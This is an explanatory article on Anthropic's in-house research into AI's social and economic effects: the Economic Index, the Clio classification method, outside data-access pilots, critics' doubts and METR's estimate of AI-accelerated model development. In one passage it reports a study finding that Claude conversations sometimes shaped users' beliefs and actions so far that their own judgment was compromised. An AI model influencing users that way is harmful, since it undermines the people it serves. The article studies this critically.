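# Anthropic's Research on AI's Social and Economic Effects: Its Claim to Credibility and Its Critics

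## The research teams and the case for working inside the company

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops and sells the Claude family of AI models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Anthropic also pays economists, social scientists and engineers to study how AI affects the people who use it, their jobs and the wider economy, and it publishes much of what they find. It also campaigns for laws on AI. The company argues that a developer can see things outsiders cannot and should make them public. Critics answer that a company that sells AI and wants particular rules for it is badly placed to judge AI's effects. Part of that dispute is about who does the research and who can overrule them.

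### From one researcher to an institute

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, heads most of this work. He began as a technology journalist, writing about supercomputers and neural networks for publications ranging from The Register to BusinessWeek, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. He then became policy director of OpenAI. At Anthropic he ran public policy for more than five years, The Verge reported, and he still writes Import AI, a newsletter with over 100,000 weekly readers.

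Clark also recruited Deep Ganguli, a computational neuroscientist by training who had been the founding research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. At Anthropic, Ganguli started the Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use Claude and how it affects them, and for a while he was its only member. Field (2025) traced the team's growth in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile for The Verge. Esin Durmus joined in February 2023, a month before Claude's launch. The team had three members when it ran an exercise in which about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans set rules for a chatbot. By late 2025 it had nine, in a company of more than 2,000.

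At first the researchers could only test models before release and guess what people would do with them. Once Claude had customers, they built Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, a tool that uses Claude to sort conversations into categories and shows researchers only the totals. Ganguli told Field that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" that tech companies have reasons to keep quiet. Management seldom assigned the team its projects. Ganguli met the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, once a month and spoke with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, irregularly. Amodei once messaged him to suggest studying AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing such a study. That work became the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the work tasks people use Claude for.

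A nine-person team with that much latitude looked fragile. *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*, The Verge's introduction to a December 2025 podcast episode, raised the possibility that the team would look good on paper until it quietly went away. The team still exists, now as part of the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic created the Institute early in 2026 and put three existing groups into it: Societal Impacts, Economic Research (which tracks AI's effect on jobs and the economy) and the Frontier Red Team (which stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do). Clark left his policy post to lead the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. Its first hires included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI and was hired to connect the economics work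 to model training.

### What the split from Public Policy secures

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was enlarging its Public Policy team, the separate group that argues for the company's positions on laws and regulation. It put Sarah Heck, who had worked on policy at the White House National Security Council and the payments firm Stripe, in charge. The team's subjects include model safety and transparency, export controls and the effect of data centres on household electricity bills. In August 2026 the company added a more senior post, chief global affairs officer, and appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. He leads what Anthropic described as its work on policy and government relationships worldwide. He reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to a spokesperson cited in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to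 tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026).

So, on paper, the people who measure AI's effects are separate from those who write the lobbying positions. Events at OpenAI suggest why that separation might matter. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. WIRED, excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, cited four unnamed people who said that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two economists leaving. According to WIRED's sources, Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between serious research and work as a "de facto advocacy arm", a phrase that eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* repeats.

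OpenAI disputes this, saying that it only widened the team's scope and that its economists still publish rigorous analysis. After the resignation, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and so had to take responsibility for outcomes, as Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports. The evidence against OpenAI is thin, consisting of anonymous sources and one leaked message. But it is notable that the economists reported to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Particle News's summary. Cunningham now works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

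Anthropic avoids that arrangement by giving the Institute its own head. Readers can also tell research from advocacy, at least by the name of the group that wrote each document. Otherwise the separation is rather loose. Clark moved directly from one side to the other. Durmus told Field that the Societal Impacts team works especially closely with three other teams, including policy. Anthropic's website lists the Institute's research agenda under "Policy". And when the company announced the new structure, it set no rule about who may delay or veto a paper, the issue over which the OpenAI economists reportedly ran into trouble.

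Findings also do not stay with the research teams. Societal Impacts asked Claude users what they hoped and feared from AI, and nearly 81,000 answered. Daniela Amodei then drew on their answers in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), mentioning a lawyer in India who took up *Hamlet* and a worker in Colombia who found time to cook with a parent. This is not improper, but it is research used as publicity, and the company's organisational structure does not prevent it.

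### The argument for doing it inside

Anthropic's first argument for doing this research inside the company is access. A developer holds the records of how people use its models, and its staff work with new models before anyone else can. The Institute recruits people to help it reveal, in Anthropic's words, "what only a frontier lab can see". Anthropic had long claimed that good safety research requires close contact with the most advanced systems, and it extended that claim to social research in the agenda it published on 7 May (Anthropic, 2026).

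Researchers inside Anthropic may also see changes before they reach other employers, if the company's own engineers use new models first. The company reports early evidence that software jobs are changing radically. It promises more detailed and more frequent data from the Economic Index, and hopes to provide early warning of disruption. The case for publishing the findings is that they can help governments, other organisations and the public make better decisions about AI. Anthropic also says the research will shape its own conduct, including how it releases new technology.

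The claim about access is sound for usage, since nobody outside the company can count what people ask Claude to do. It is much weaker for effects, because the records end with the conversation. Miles McCain, who built Clio, told Field that this leaves researchers "to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be", and called it a really important limitation. The claim about early warning is also weak, because programmers at an AI company are a very unrepresentative workforce. What happens to them first may happen to others later, differently, or not at all.

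The last link, publication, holds only if the company also publishes bad news. There is some evidence that it does. With Clio, McCain and a colleague found a network of bots that used Claude's free version to write spam and that Anthropic's safety filters had missed, and the company let them publish the finding. In January 2026 Anthropic published a study in which its researchers searched 1.5 million conversations for what they called severe disempowerment, meaning that the AI had shaped a user's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that the person's own judgment was fundamentally compromised. The potential for it appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,000 to one in 10,000, depending on the subject. The researchers noted that even these low rates affect a substantial number of people. They also found that users tended to like these exchanges, a result unlikely to help the company's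 image.

### The objection

Critics object that the company chooses the research questions, controls the data, decides what to publish and pays the researchers.

Anthropic's choice of questions reflects better on the company than one might expect. The agenda covers four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, new threats and resilience to them, the behaviour of AI systems in everyday use, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Several of its questions are awkward for a company that sells AI. One is how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior tasks they used to learn from. Another is whether AI companies and governments could together slow the technology's spread sector by sector, much as central banks manage inflation. But the staff who drew up the list work for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot see which questions they dropped.

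Anthropic has nearly complete control of the data. It let three outside groups run their own analyses in a 2026 pilot, but it also decides whether and how to widen that access. Field observed that what the team publishes is "subject to approval from Anthropic", unlike work at the universities and non-profits most of its members came from. Ganguli said that in four years he had never felt unsupported by the leadership. He may well be right, but he is an employee, press officers never left the reporter's side in the building where he spoke, and his account covers only the past. Field also noted that Anthropic had angered David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, by opposing a moratorium on state AI laws, and that an unwelcome report could further strain relations with the administration.

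Salaries in the industry often run to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, with stock options that may be worth millions, and Anthropic spent the autumn of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public. Durmus told Field that a healthy culture and a good purpose matter more to her than pay, but a researcher with options still has a stake in how the world sees the company. Anthropic also describes the team as measuring Claude's effects on people and using the results "to improve our models and products", a reasonable aim that makes the work partly product research. These interests could affect the research without anyone shading a number, if they keep some studies from starting.

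### The formal checks

Anthropic can point to two legal devices. The first is its status as a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that directors of such a company may pursue a stated public mission and the interests of people the company affects alongside the financial interests of stockholders. Anthropic judged this insufficient because the directors are still accountable only to stockholders. It therefore created the second device, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body of trustees who hold a special class of share that has no economic value but carries the right to elect directors, by now four of the seven.

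When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) stated that the trustees hold no equity in the company. This separates them from its financial interests, but their independence from management looks less clear after the summer of 2026, because Cuéllar, the new head of global affairs, had been a trustee until August. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, counted four trustees in October, with Cuéllar's former seat empty. The Trust is also hard to examine. Its trust agreement is not public, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, and one of the four board seats it fills was vacant in October. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article from The Wall Street Journal, likewise called the Trust opaque.

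The Trust has only indirect power over the research, since it chooses directors but does not review papers. Anthropic did develop the Institute's agenda with the trustees and expects the Institute's findings to inform them. The trustees also contribute to the Public Benefit Report, which Anthropic will issue every year. In it, the company assesses itself against five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report closes with a commentary of about two pages from the Trust. This adds the view of people who own no part of the company, but it appears in the company's own publication and falls short of an audit.

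### An example: the wellbeing study

On 2 December 2026 the Societal Impacts team published Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), which shows both the benefits and the limits of inside access. The researchers surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and reached 624 of them again in September. They matched the answers to records of what each person had done with Claude, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026). An AI system also interviewed participants. The respondents were active, paying customers, according to iFeng's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). Participants rated their life satisfaction, sense of capability, self-knowledge (how well they understood their own thoughts and decisions) and relationships with other people.

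The team's main finding was that how much people used AI had little to do with any of the four. People who scored higher on "intentionality", a measure of how deliberately they use AI and how far they feel in control of it, tended to report higher wellbeing. The strongest link was with self-knowledge, a correlation of 0.36, according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). Intentionality therefore accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in self-knowledge, which is respectable for a survey but far from decisive.

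Over the six months, three of the measures barely changed, but capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12. Among people aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, three times the average drop, though iFeng reports that figure for a single item about building new skills and knowledge. In the interviews, a quarter of this age group said AI had eroded one of their skills, compared with 7 per cent of those aged 45 and over. People most often mentioned losing the ability to write code by hand and to think independently. Yet those who used Claude more over the period reported, if anything, slightly higher capability, and 80 per cent of the people interviewed about skills said they had improved a skill or gained a new one.

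Anthropic calls the study "an early attempt" and describes its results as associations, and that caution is warranted. Everyone in the sample used Claude, so the fall in capability can't be compared with any change among non-users. iFeng told its readers that AI should not take the blame because the fall did not track usage, but the same would be true if AI had lowered capability equally in light and heavy users. More than two thirds of the original respondents are also missing from the second round. The headline comparison is uneven because intentionality and wellbeing both come from the same person's questionnaire answers, whereas minutes of use come from a server log. People who think well of themselves will tend to score high on both questionnaire measures, so one would expect intentionality to correlate more strongly with wellbeing than minutes of use do, even if time spent mattered.

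Anthropic earns money when people use its product, so it is well served by the headline finding that the quantity of use hardly matters and the user's attitude does. The team also published details that suit the company less, especially those about young adults who feel their skills slipping.

An experiment from November 2026 gives reason to doubt the reassuring half. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (an effect of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person. Most had used AI chiefly for productivity, and many said that without it they had asked other people for help.

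The effect is small, the product is different, and loneliness is not the same as the relationship score in Anthropic's survey, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But Zhao and colleagues changed how much people used AI and measured what followed, which tests causation in a way that a correlation with minutes of use cannot. They work at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, and did not need to be inside Anthropic to study this question.

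## The Anthropic Economic Index and what outsiders make of it

Anthropic published the first Economic Index report in February 2025 and has extended the series several times since. Every edition reports percentages derived from private conversations, and many disputes about the Index stem from how Anthropic derives them.

### How a conversation becomes a percentage

Suppose a schoolteacher asks Claude to write a letter to parents about a class trip. Claude writes it in a single reply. The teacher pastes it into a word processor, rewrites half of it and sends it out.

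The conversation counts only if it is in the sample. Ganguli explained in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that Anthropic took about a million conversations from a seven-day period for the first report. All of them came from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, the chat website. If the school had bought a Team or Enterprise plan, Anthropic would have left the conversation out.

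Clio, Anthropic's sorting tool, then applies a fixed set of questions to each conversation. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) call the answers "facets" in *Clio*. Software counts some of them directly, such as the number of turns, and Claude supplies the rest, such as the topic, by reading the conversation. For the Index, a language model also judged whether each conversation had anything to do with an occupational task, and Anthropic discarded those that did not. The teacher's letter passes this filter, but the same request from a parent who had volunteered to organise the trip would probably pass too, because the text looks the same. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged at the launch that it cannot know for certain whether someone was using Claude for work.

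Next, Clio matches the conversation to the task that best represents what the AI did, chosen from the roughly 20,000 work tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue. For the letter, that might be a teacher's task of communicating with parents or a secretary's task of drafting correspondence. The task determines the occupation, which in turn determines whether the letter counts towards education or office administration. The user's actual job does not affect the classification. Belshaw, a Claude user, made this point in *The occupational classification of a conversation does not necessarily mean the user was a professional in that field*, where he said that Anthropic would probably take him for a programmer or data analyst, though he is neither.

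Claude also labels how the person worked, using the Index's five patterns. Two count as automation: "directive", where the user hands over the whole task with little further discussion, and "feedback loop", where Claude keeps working in response to results such as error messages. The other three count as augmentation: refining a piece of work together, learning about something, and having Claude check work already done. The teacher's letter is directive, and therefore automation, even though the teacher wrote half of the final text. Anthropic's caveats include nearly the same example, with a memo instead of a letter. The opposite mistake is also possible, since someone who asks five times for a shorter version may count as collaborating with Claude even though Claude does all the writing.

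Clio then groups the short descriptions. When analysts use it to explore freely, it turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, and sorts the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Claude names the resulting groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. For the Index, O*NET supplies the categories instead, and the letter becomes a tiny part of the percentage published for one of them. Clio keeps a group only if it contains enough separate conversations from enough separate accounts, so that nobody can recognise an individual in it, and Claude then removes any group whose description still contains private details. These checks protect users but can exclude rare activities.

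No outsider can trace that percentage back to the letter to check whether Claude classified it correctly. Anthropic's own researchers cannot either, so the best evidence that Clio works is indirect. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. That is a good result, but the test was probably easy, since chats written to fit a category are likely to be tidier than real ones. The test also covered only topics. It is harder to judge whether a conversation was for work, or whether the user collaborated or delegated. The first Index paper describes further checks on the task matching in an appendix, but Anthropic ran those too.

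Classification errors matter more in small categories. If Clio misplaced 6 per cent of conversations, a category with 37 per cent of the total would hardly change, but one with 0.1 per cent could consist mostly of mistakes.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold the text. Tamkin and colleagues also mention a commercial reason, which is that competitors could learn about a company's customers from usage data. They estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so it is cheap to study a new question with the data, but only Anthropic can run the analysis.

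### What the reports found

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues set out the first results in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025). The paper gives its sample as over four million conversations, whereas the launch post describes a dataset of about one million. Programming dominated. The launch post set each field's share of work-related conversations beside its share of American workers:

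| Field | Share of Claude conversations | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 37.2% | 3.4% |
| Arts and media | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Office and administrative | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Transportation | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Use was highest in occupations with middling to high pay, such as programming and copywriting, and low in both the lowest-paid occupations, such as shampooing, and the highest-paid, such as obstetrics. About 36 per cent of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4 per cent did in three quarters or more. Anthropic saw no evidence of whole jobs being automated. A task counts as showing AI use if enough conversations match it, but the Index does not record how often people do the same task without Claude, so it cannot show how much of an occupation's work has moved to AI.

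The finding that attracted most interest was that augmentation accounted for 57 per cent of use and automation for 43 per cent. Anthropic took this to mean that AI worked with people, rather than replacing them, in just over half of cases. This majority is not very robust. More than half of the augmentation total, 31.3 points, came from conversations in which the user and Claude refined something over several rounds. If Claude had done the whole job in about a quarter of those, the majority would disappear. Correcting errors like the one with the teacher's letter would instead raise augmentation's share, and nobody knows which kind of error is more common. Even when a user does collaborate with Claude, the collaboration can replace someone else, such as a junior colleague who used to do that work.

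The third report, Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025, compared usage across countries and US states and looked for the first time at business use through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic reported that people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average. It also warned that these tasks were unusually common in Brazil but not the most common there; software engineering still led almost everywhere.

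In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced five "economic primitives", simple measures of each conversation: the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal. Claude produced these measures by answering questions about transcripts from November 2025. Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24 per cent of conversations. It also reported that augmentation had risen to just over half of Claude.ai use, so it must have dipped since the first report. Automation still dominated API use, as one would expect when one program calls another.

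The success measure is the most problematic of the five. An independent explorer of the published data, also titled *Anthropic Economic Index*, puts the success rate on Claude.ai at 66.9 per cent. Anthropic deserves credit for releasing data in which a third of conversations fail, but Claude both did the work and judged whether it succeeded. A transcript often ends the same way whether the user got what they needed or gave up, and code that looks finished may fail an hour later. The real rate could be much lower or somewhat higher.

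Open data at least lets other people find problems, including problems in their own work. The explorer puts augmentation at 65.3 per cent, more than ten points higher than in Anthropic's report. It also lists an average of 3.09 minutes for a task without AI and 15.35 minutes with it, and presents this as a fivefold speed-up, so the labels or units must be wrong somewhere. Editions are also difficult to compare because, as Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index*, a set of reference notes, points out, the Claude models involved change from one report to the next. A small shift in augmentation may reflect a change in how people work, or just a different model.

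Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) replaced the seven-day samples with a sample of some conversations from every day. Researchers can now track use by the hour, and it broadly follows the working week. The report also included the first results of a survey that Anthropic linked to respondents' use of Claude. People who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take over more of their tasks within a year. They were also the most optimistic about their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work.

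A survey like this adds information missing from the logs by asking people directly about their jobs. But its respondents all use Claude, and people whose employers have replaced them with an AI system are unlikely to be among the keenest users. Enthusiasm for AI may also lead people to delegate more and worry less, even if delegation and worry don't affect each other.

### One company's users and the wider economy

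Economists have used the Index despite these problems. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, combines its automation data with payroll records. The paper finds that employment of workers in their early twenties fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, and finds no such fall where people mostly work with it. This is a good use of the Index, because the evidence on employment comes from the payroll records and Anthropic's data only sort the occupations. Random labelling errors would tend to weaken a pattern like this, so they are unlikely to have created it. Systematic errors would be more serious, for example if Claude were more likely to label tasks as automated in the kinds of work where young people were losing jobs for other reasons.

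The most common objection is that Claude's customers don't represent the economy as a whole. Anthropic agrees, and said at the launch that Claude's reputation for coding probably inflated that category and that it did not consider the data a representative sample of AI use in general. The programmers' large lead in the Index therefore reflects both AI itself and who buys Claude, and the Index alone cannot separate the two.

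The hosts of the podcast Justified Posteriors discussed the first paper in *Claude Just Refereed the Anthropic Economic Index*. They were not surprised that coding and writing were prominent, but were puzzled that managerial tasks scored so low when AI seems well suited to scheduling and time management. The matching step may partly explain this. When a manager asks Claude for a tactful email to an underperforming employee, the conversation could be matched to a writing task even though the manager is doing managerial work.

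Other companies' records seem to have a similar gap. Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, reports that Bick and colleagues compared workers' survey answers about their AI use with chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft. The two sources barely agreed, with correlations as low as 0.10. The logs showed no use for directing an organisation's operations, a category that covers 43 per cent of workers. Voss treats the surveys as accurate, but people misremember what they do, and a correlation near zero shows only that at least one of the two measures is poor. As far as Voss describes it, the comparison did not use Claude's records. Still, Anthropic's method starts from the same kind of material, and there is no obvious reason why it would avoid the problem.

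Consumer chats are also a poor guide to what firms do. In the January data, 46 per cent of Claude.ai conversations were for work, compared with 74 per cent of API use. The first report covered only consumer chats. Adding API data helped, but an API transcript shows only what task a company's software gave Claude, not whether the company reorganised a department around the answer or whether anyone lost a job.

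### The AI Observatory

In August 2026 a group of academics offered the AI Observatory, a public platform for studying real conversations with AI, as an alternative to company data. Shayne Longpre, a recent PhD graduate of the MIT Media Lab, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, led the project. In Guo's MIT Technology Review article, *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Reuel complained of company reporting that "there is no independent source to corroborate it", and Longpre added that no single company's report gives the whole picture.

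The team combined seven existing datasets that earlier researchers had gathered with users' consent, totaling 24,521 conversations and 85,633 turns (a turn is a prompt and its reply). About 5,000 people produced these conversations between 2023 and 2025, using 52 models that included ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. The Observatory classifies what users ask an AI to do, what the request is about and how each follow-up relates to the task before it. One conversation can belong to several categories, so the teacher's letter could count as both teaching and clerical work.

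In the Observatory's best-known result, Longpre, Reuel and colleagues found that the Anthropic Index's method would exclude 48 per cent of the conversations in their sample as unrelated to work. The excluded conversations contained more sensitive material than the rest. Readers who know AI use mainly through the Index would therefore miss much of what people discuss with chatbots, including much of what might harm users.

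The 48 per cent figure describes the Observatory's sample. It does not mean that Anthropic discarded or hid that share of Claude's traffic. The Index is meant to measure economic tasks, so it is reasonable to leave out private conversations. Anthropic has also published its own estimate of non-work use. In the January data, 34.7 per cent of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 19.3 per cent were coursework. Anthropic had therefore reported that more than half of Claude.ai use was not for work, seven months before the Observatory appeared. This total and the Observatory's figure measure slightly different things, since a student's coding exercise can match a work task.

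*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the public collection of chatbot conversations WildChat, makes a stronger version of the complaint, arguing that companies leave some of what users do "unspoken and unaccounted for". Sexual content is an obvious candidate. The Index could hardly report much of it, because the work filter is applied first. The Clio paper, which did not use that filter, covered consumer conversations of every kind and reported people analysing their dreams and having Claude run fantasy role-playing games, along with attempts to abuse the service. But Anthropic does not regularly report on private use in the detail that the Index gives to work, so readers know that 35 per cent of conversations are personal but not how many involve sex, loneliness or a medical scare.

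The Observatory could fill that gap only partly, because its results depend heavily on which datasets went into it. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applied the Observatory's categories to three public collections. Adult or illicit content appeared in 1.8 per cent of conversations in one collection, 4.6 per cent in WildChat and 10.4 per cent in the third. Simple classifiers given only the users' side of a conversation also identified which of two collections it came from with 63 to 97 per cent accuracy for the pairs tested, where guessing would give 50. A different mix of sources could therefore have made the Observatory's 48 per cent noticeably higher or lower.

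WildChat's users found a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for people who build AI models, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* says they are probably more technical than average. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two public collections and found that WildChat was full of requests for image-generation prompts, while the other collection contained many attempts to test a model's limits. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic objects that public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the independent evidence supports the claim. In the same post, Anthropic concedes that analyses by AI labs "often answer the lab's questions" and not those of outside researchers.

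The Observatory is also small. It has about five conversations per person and fewer than 500 per model, spread over three years, while Anthropic sampled a million in a week. Researchers can't use it to track changes from month to month or to learn much about the Claude users in its sample. They also can't use it to corroborate the Index in the sense Reuel had in mind, because a disagreement between the two might only reflect differences in the people sampled. Its advantage is that other researchers can go back to the public collections it builds on, read the conversations and dispute a label.

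A third approach is to ask users for their own records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with each person's age and gender. The histories contain 202,590 conversations, about 160 per person, which is enough to see habits change. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people delegated a task did not grow, while the share in which they expressed themselves rose from a few per cent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. People who agree to share their entire chat history are an unusual group, and they use ChatGPT rather than Claude, so the result does not refute anything in the Index. But self-expression grew fastest, and a catalogue of work tasks has no category for it.

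## Studies that outsiders could check, and studies they could not

Researchers can learn only a little about Claude from public collections and donated ChatGPT histories. They need Anthropic's records to learn more, and the company opened some of these to outsiders in 2026. Three research groups queried its usage data, and METR's evaluators also read confidential material about its research. Meanwhile, Anthropic's economists published two studies of the company's staff.

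### The data-access pilot

The Societal Impacts team began the pilot in February 2026 with three partners: the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the team chose groups that had expertise it lacked and that it already knew and trusted to cope with a rough first attempt. That is a sensible way to run a trial, but it means Anthropic picked the people who would examine it.

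Each group wrote its own research questions. The Societal Impacts team helped phrase them for Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, and Anthropic then ran the analysis on its own servers at its own expense. Stanford and Oxford each received results on about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. METR received results on a similar number from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The pilot covered only Free, Pro and Max accounts, not business customers on Team, Enterprise and API plans. The partners saw categories, short descriptions and counts, but not the conversations themselves.

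The partners' contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise, Anthropic had no say in the findings, and the partners may publish results that embarrass it. The last two grounds are rather open to interpretation, since a dispute over what a result means could easily become a dispute about accuracy. Anthropic says it used the accuracy ground only to correct descriptions of how the tool works.

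Before handing over any data, Anthropic's staff read every category description. They altered or removed 1.9 per cent of Stanford's categories, 3.33 per cent of Oxford's and 1.8 per cent of METR's. In each study, the affected categories covered less than 5 per cent of the conversations. These rates exclude a question that Anthropic dropped from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading categories. Anthropic may well have been right, but Oxford's researchers could not see the answers and judge for themselves. Anthropic shared most of the evidence of misuse and withheld only descriptions of how users got round its safeguards, so outsiders can't use the data to study those methods.

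The partners also had little chance to test and revise their questions on Claude data, because every new round would have required another privacy review. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks, since small changes in wording can alter Claude's answers. The partners practised on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and check the labels. But some questions that had worked on WildChat's more casual chats produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and nobody could read those conversations to find out why.

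Anthropic is candid about other weaknesses. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The tool's published accuracy figures cover only topics, not judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, the subject of the Oxford study.

The privacy protections held up better. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the categories Anthropic planned to publish, with $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more. The team identified nobody, but it did link one category to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to require many more users per category. Anthropic describes no comparable outside check on whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly.

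### What the Stanford group found

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations using 17 questions about what people bring to Claude, how much control they keep and where things go wrong. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand. Their labels matched those of a small Claude model 56 per cent of the time, and they then rewrote the prompts until agreement on these samples reached 100 per cent. This is a weak test, because a model that mislabels one conversation in five would still label all ten correctly about one time in nine, even without any tuning on those same ten.

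They also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and calculated the normalised entropy of the answers, H/log K, where H is the Shannon entropy (a measure of how widely the answers spread) and K is the number of categories. This is 0 if every conversation falls into one category and 1 if they spread evenly. The question about how much was at stake scored 0.75, so the categories do separate conversations from one another. But random labels would score close to 1, so a high score is not evidence of accuracy.

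The main finding is that Claude rated 44 per cent of tasks "consequential" and another 12 per cent "high-stakes", with legal and financial guidance at the top. It based these ratings on whether each task was reversible, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do. Anthropic says in its summary that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. That overstates the result, because 34 per cent of conversations contained no task to rate. The share of all conversations is about 37 per cent.

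The study also provides a check on the Economic Index. Shao and colleagues found that the human led and Claude assisted in 72 per cent of conversations, while Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18 per cent. In the Index's January edition, augmentation made up just over half. Both figures come from the same tool and website. They cover different months and the two scales separate automation from augmentation differently, but a gap this large suggests that the balance depends heavily on how researchers define the terms.

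Some results are less flattering to Claude. About half the conversations contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down. The model alone caused 38.6 per cent of these cases, twice the share that users alone caused, and both contributed to the rest. Anthropic's summary omits this breakdown and emphasises that friction is often productive. Shao and colleagues also found that people reworked Claude's output less often on high-stakes tasks than on merely consequential ones (52 per cent against 60), and they warn that oversight may weaken where it matters most. They acknowledge having only aggregated data, which kept them from following individual conversations.

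In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished, though it had posted early results from both. Oxford found that users tend to be more positive when Claude is warm, though either could be causing the other. METR found that newer models seem to save programmers more time. That finding relies on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates correlated with real completion times from an earlier study, but estimates can correlate well with real times and still be consistently double them.

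The partners therefore chose their own questions and reached their own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled who took part, which conversations were sampled, which model labelled them and what data left the company. Anthropic published the exact outputs that the partners received, so anyone can redo the arithmetic, though not the labelling.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR had much deeper access in a separate project on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR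 called this access "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI).

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

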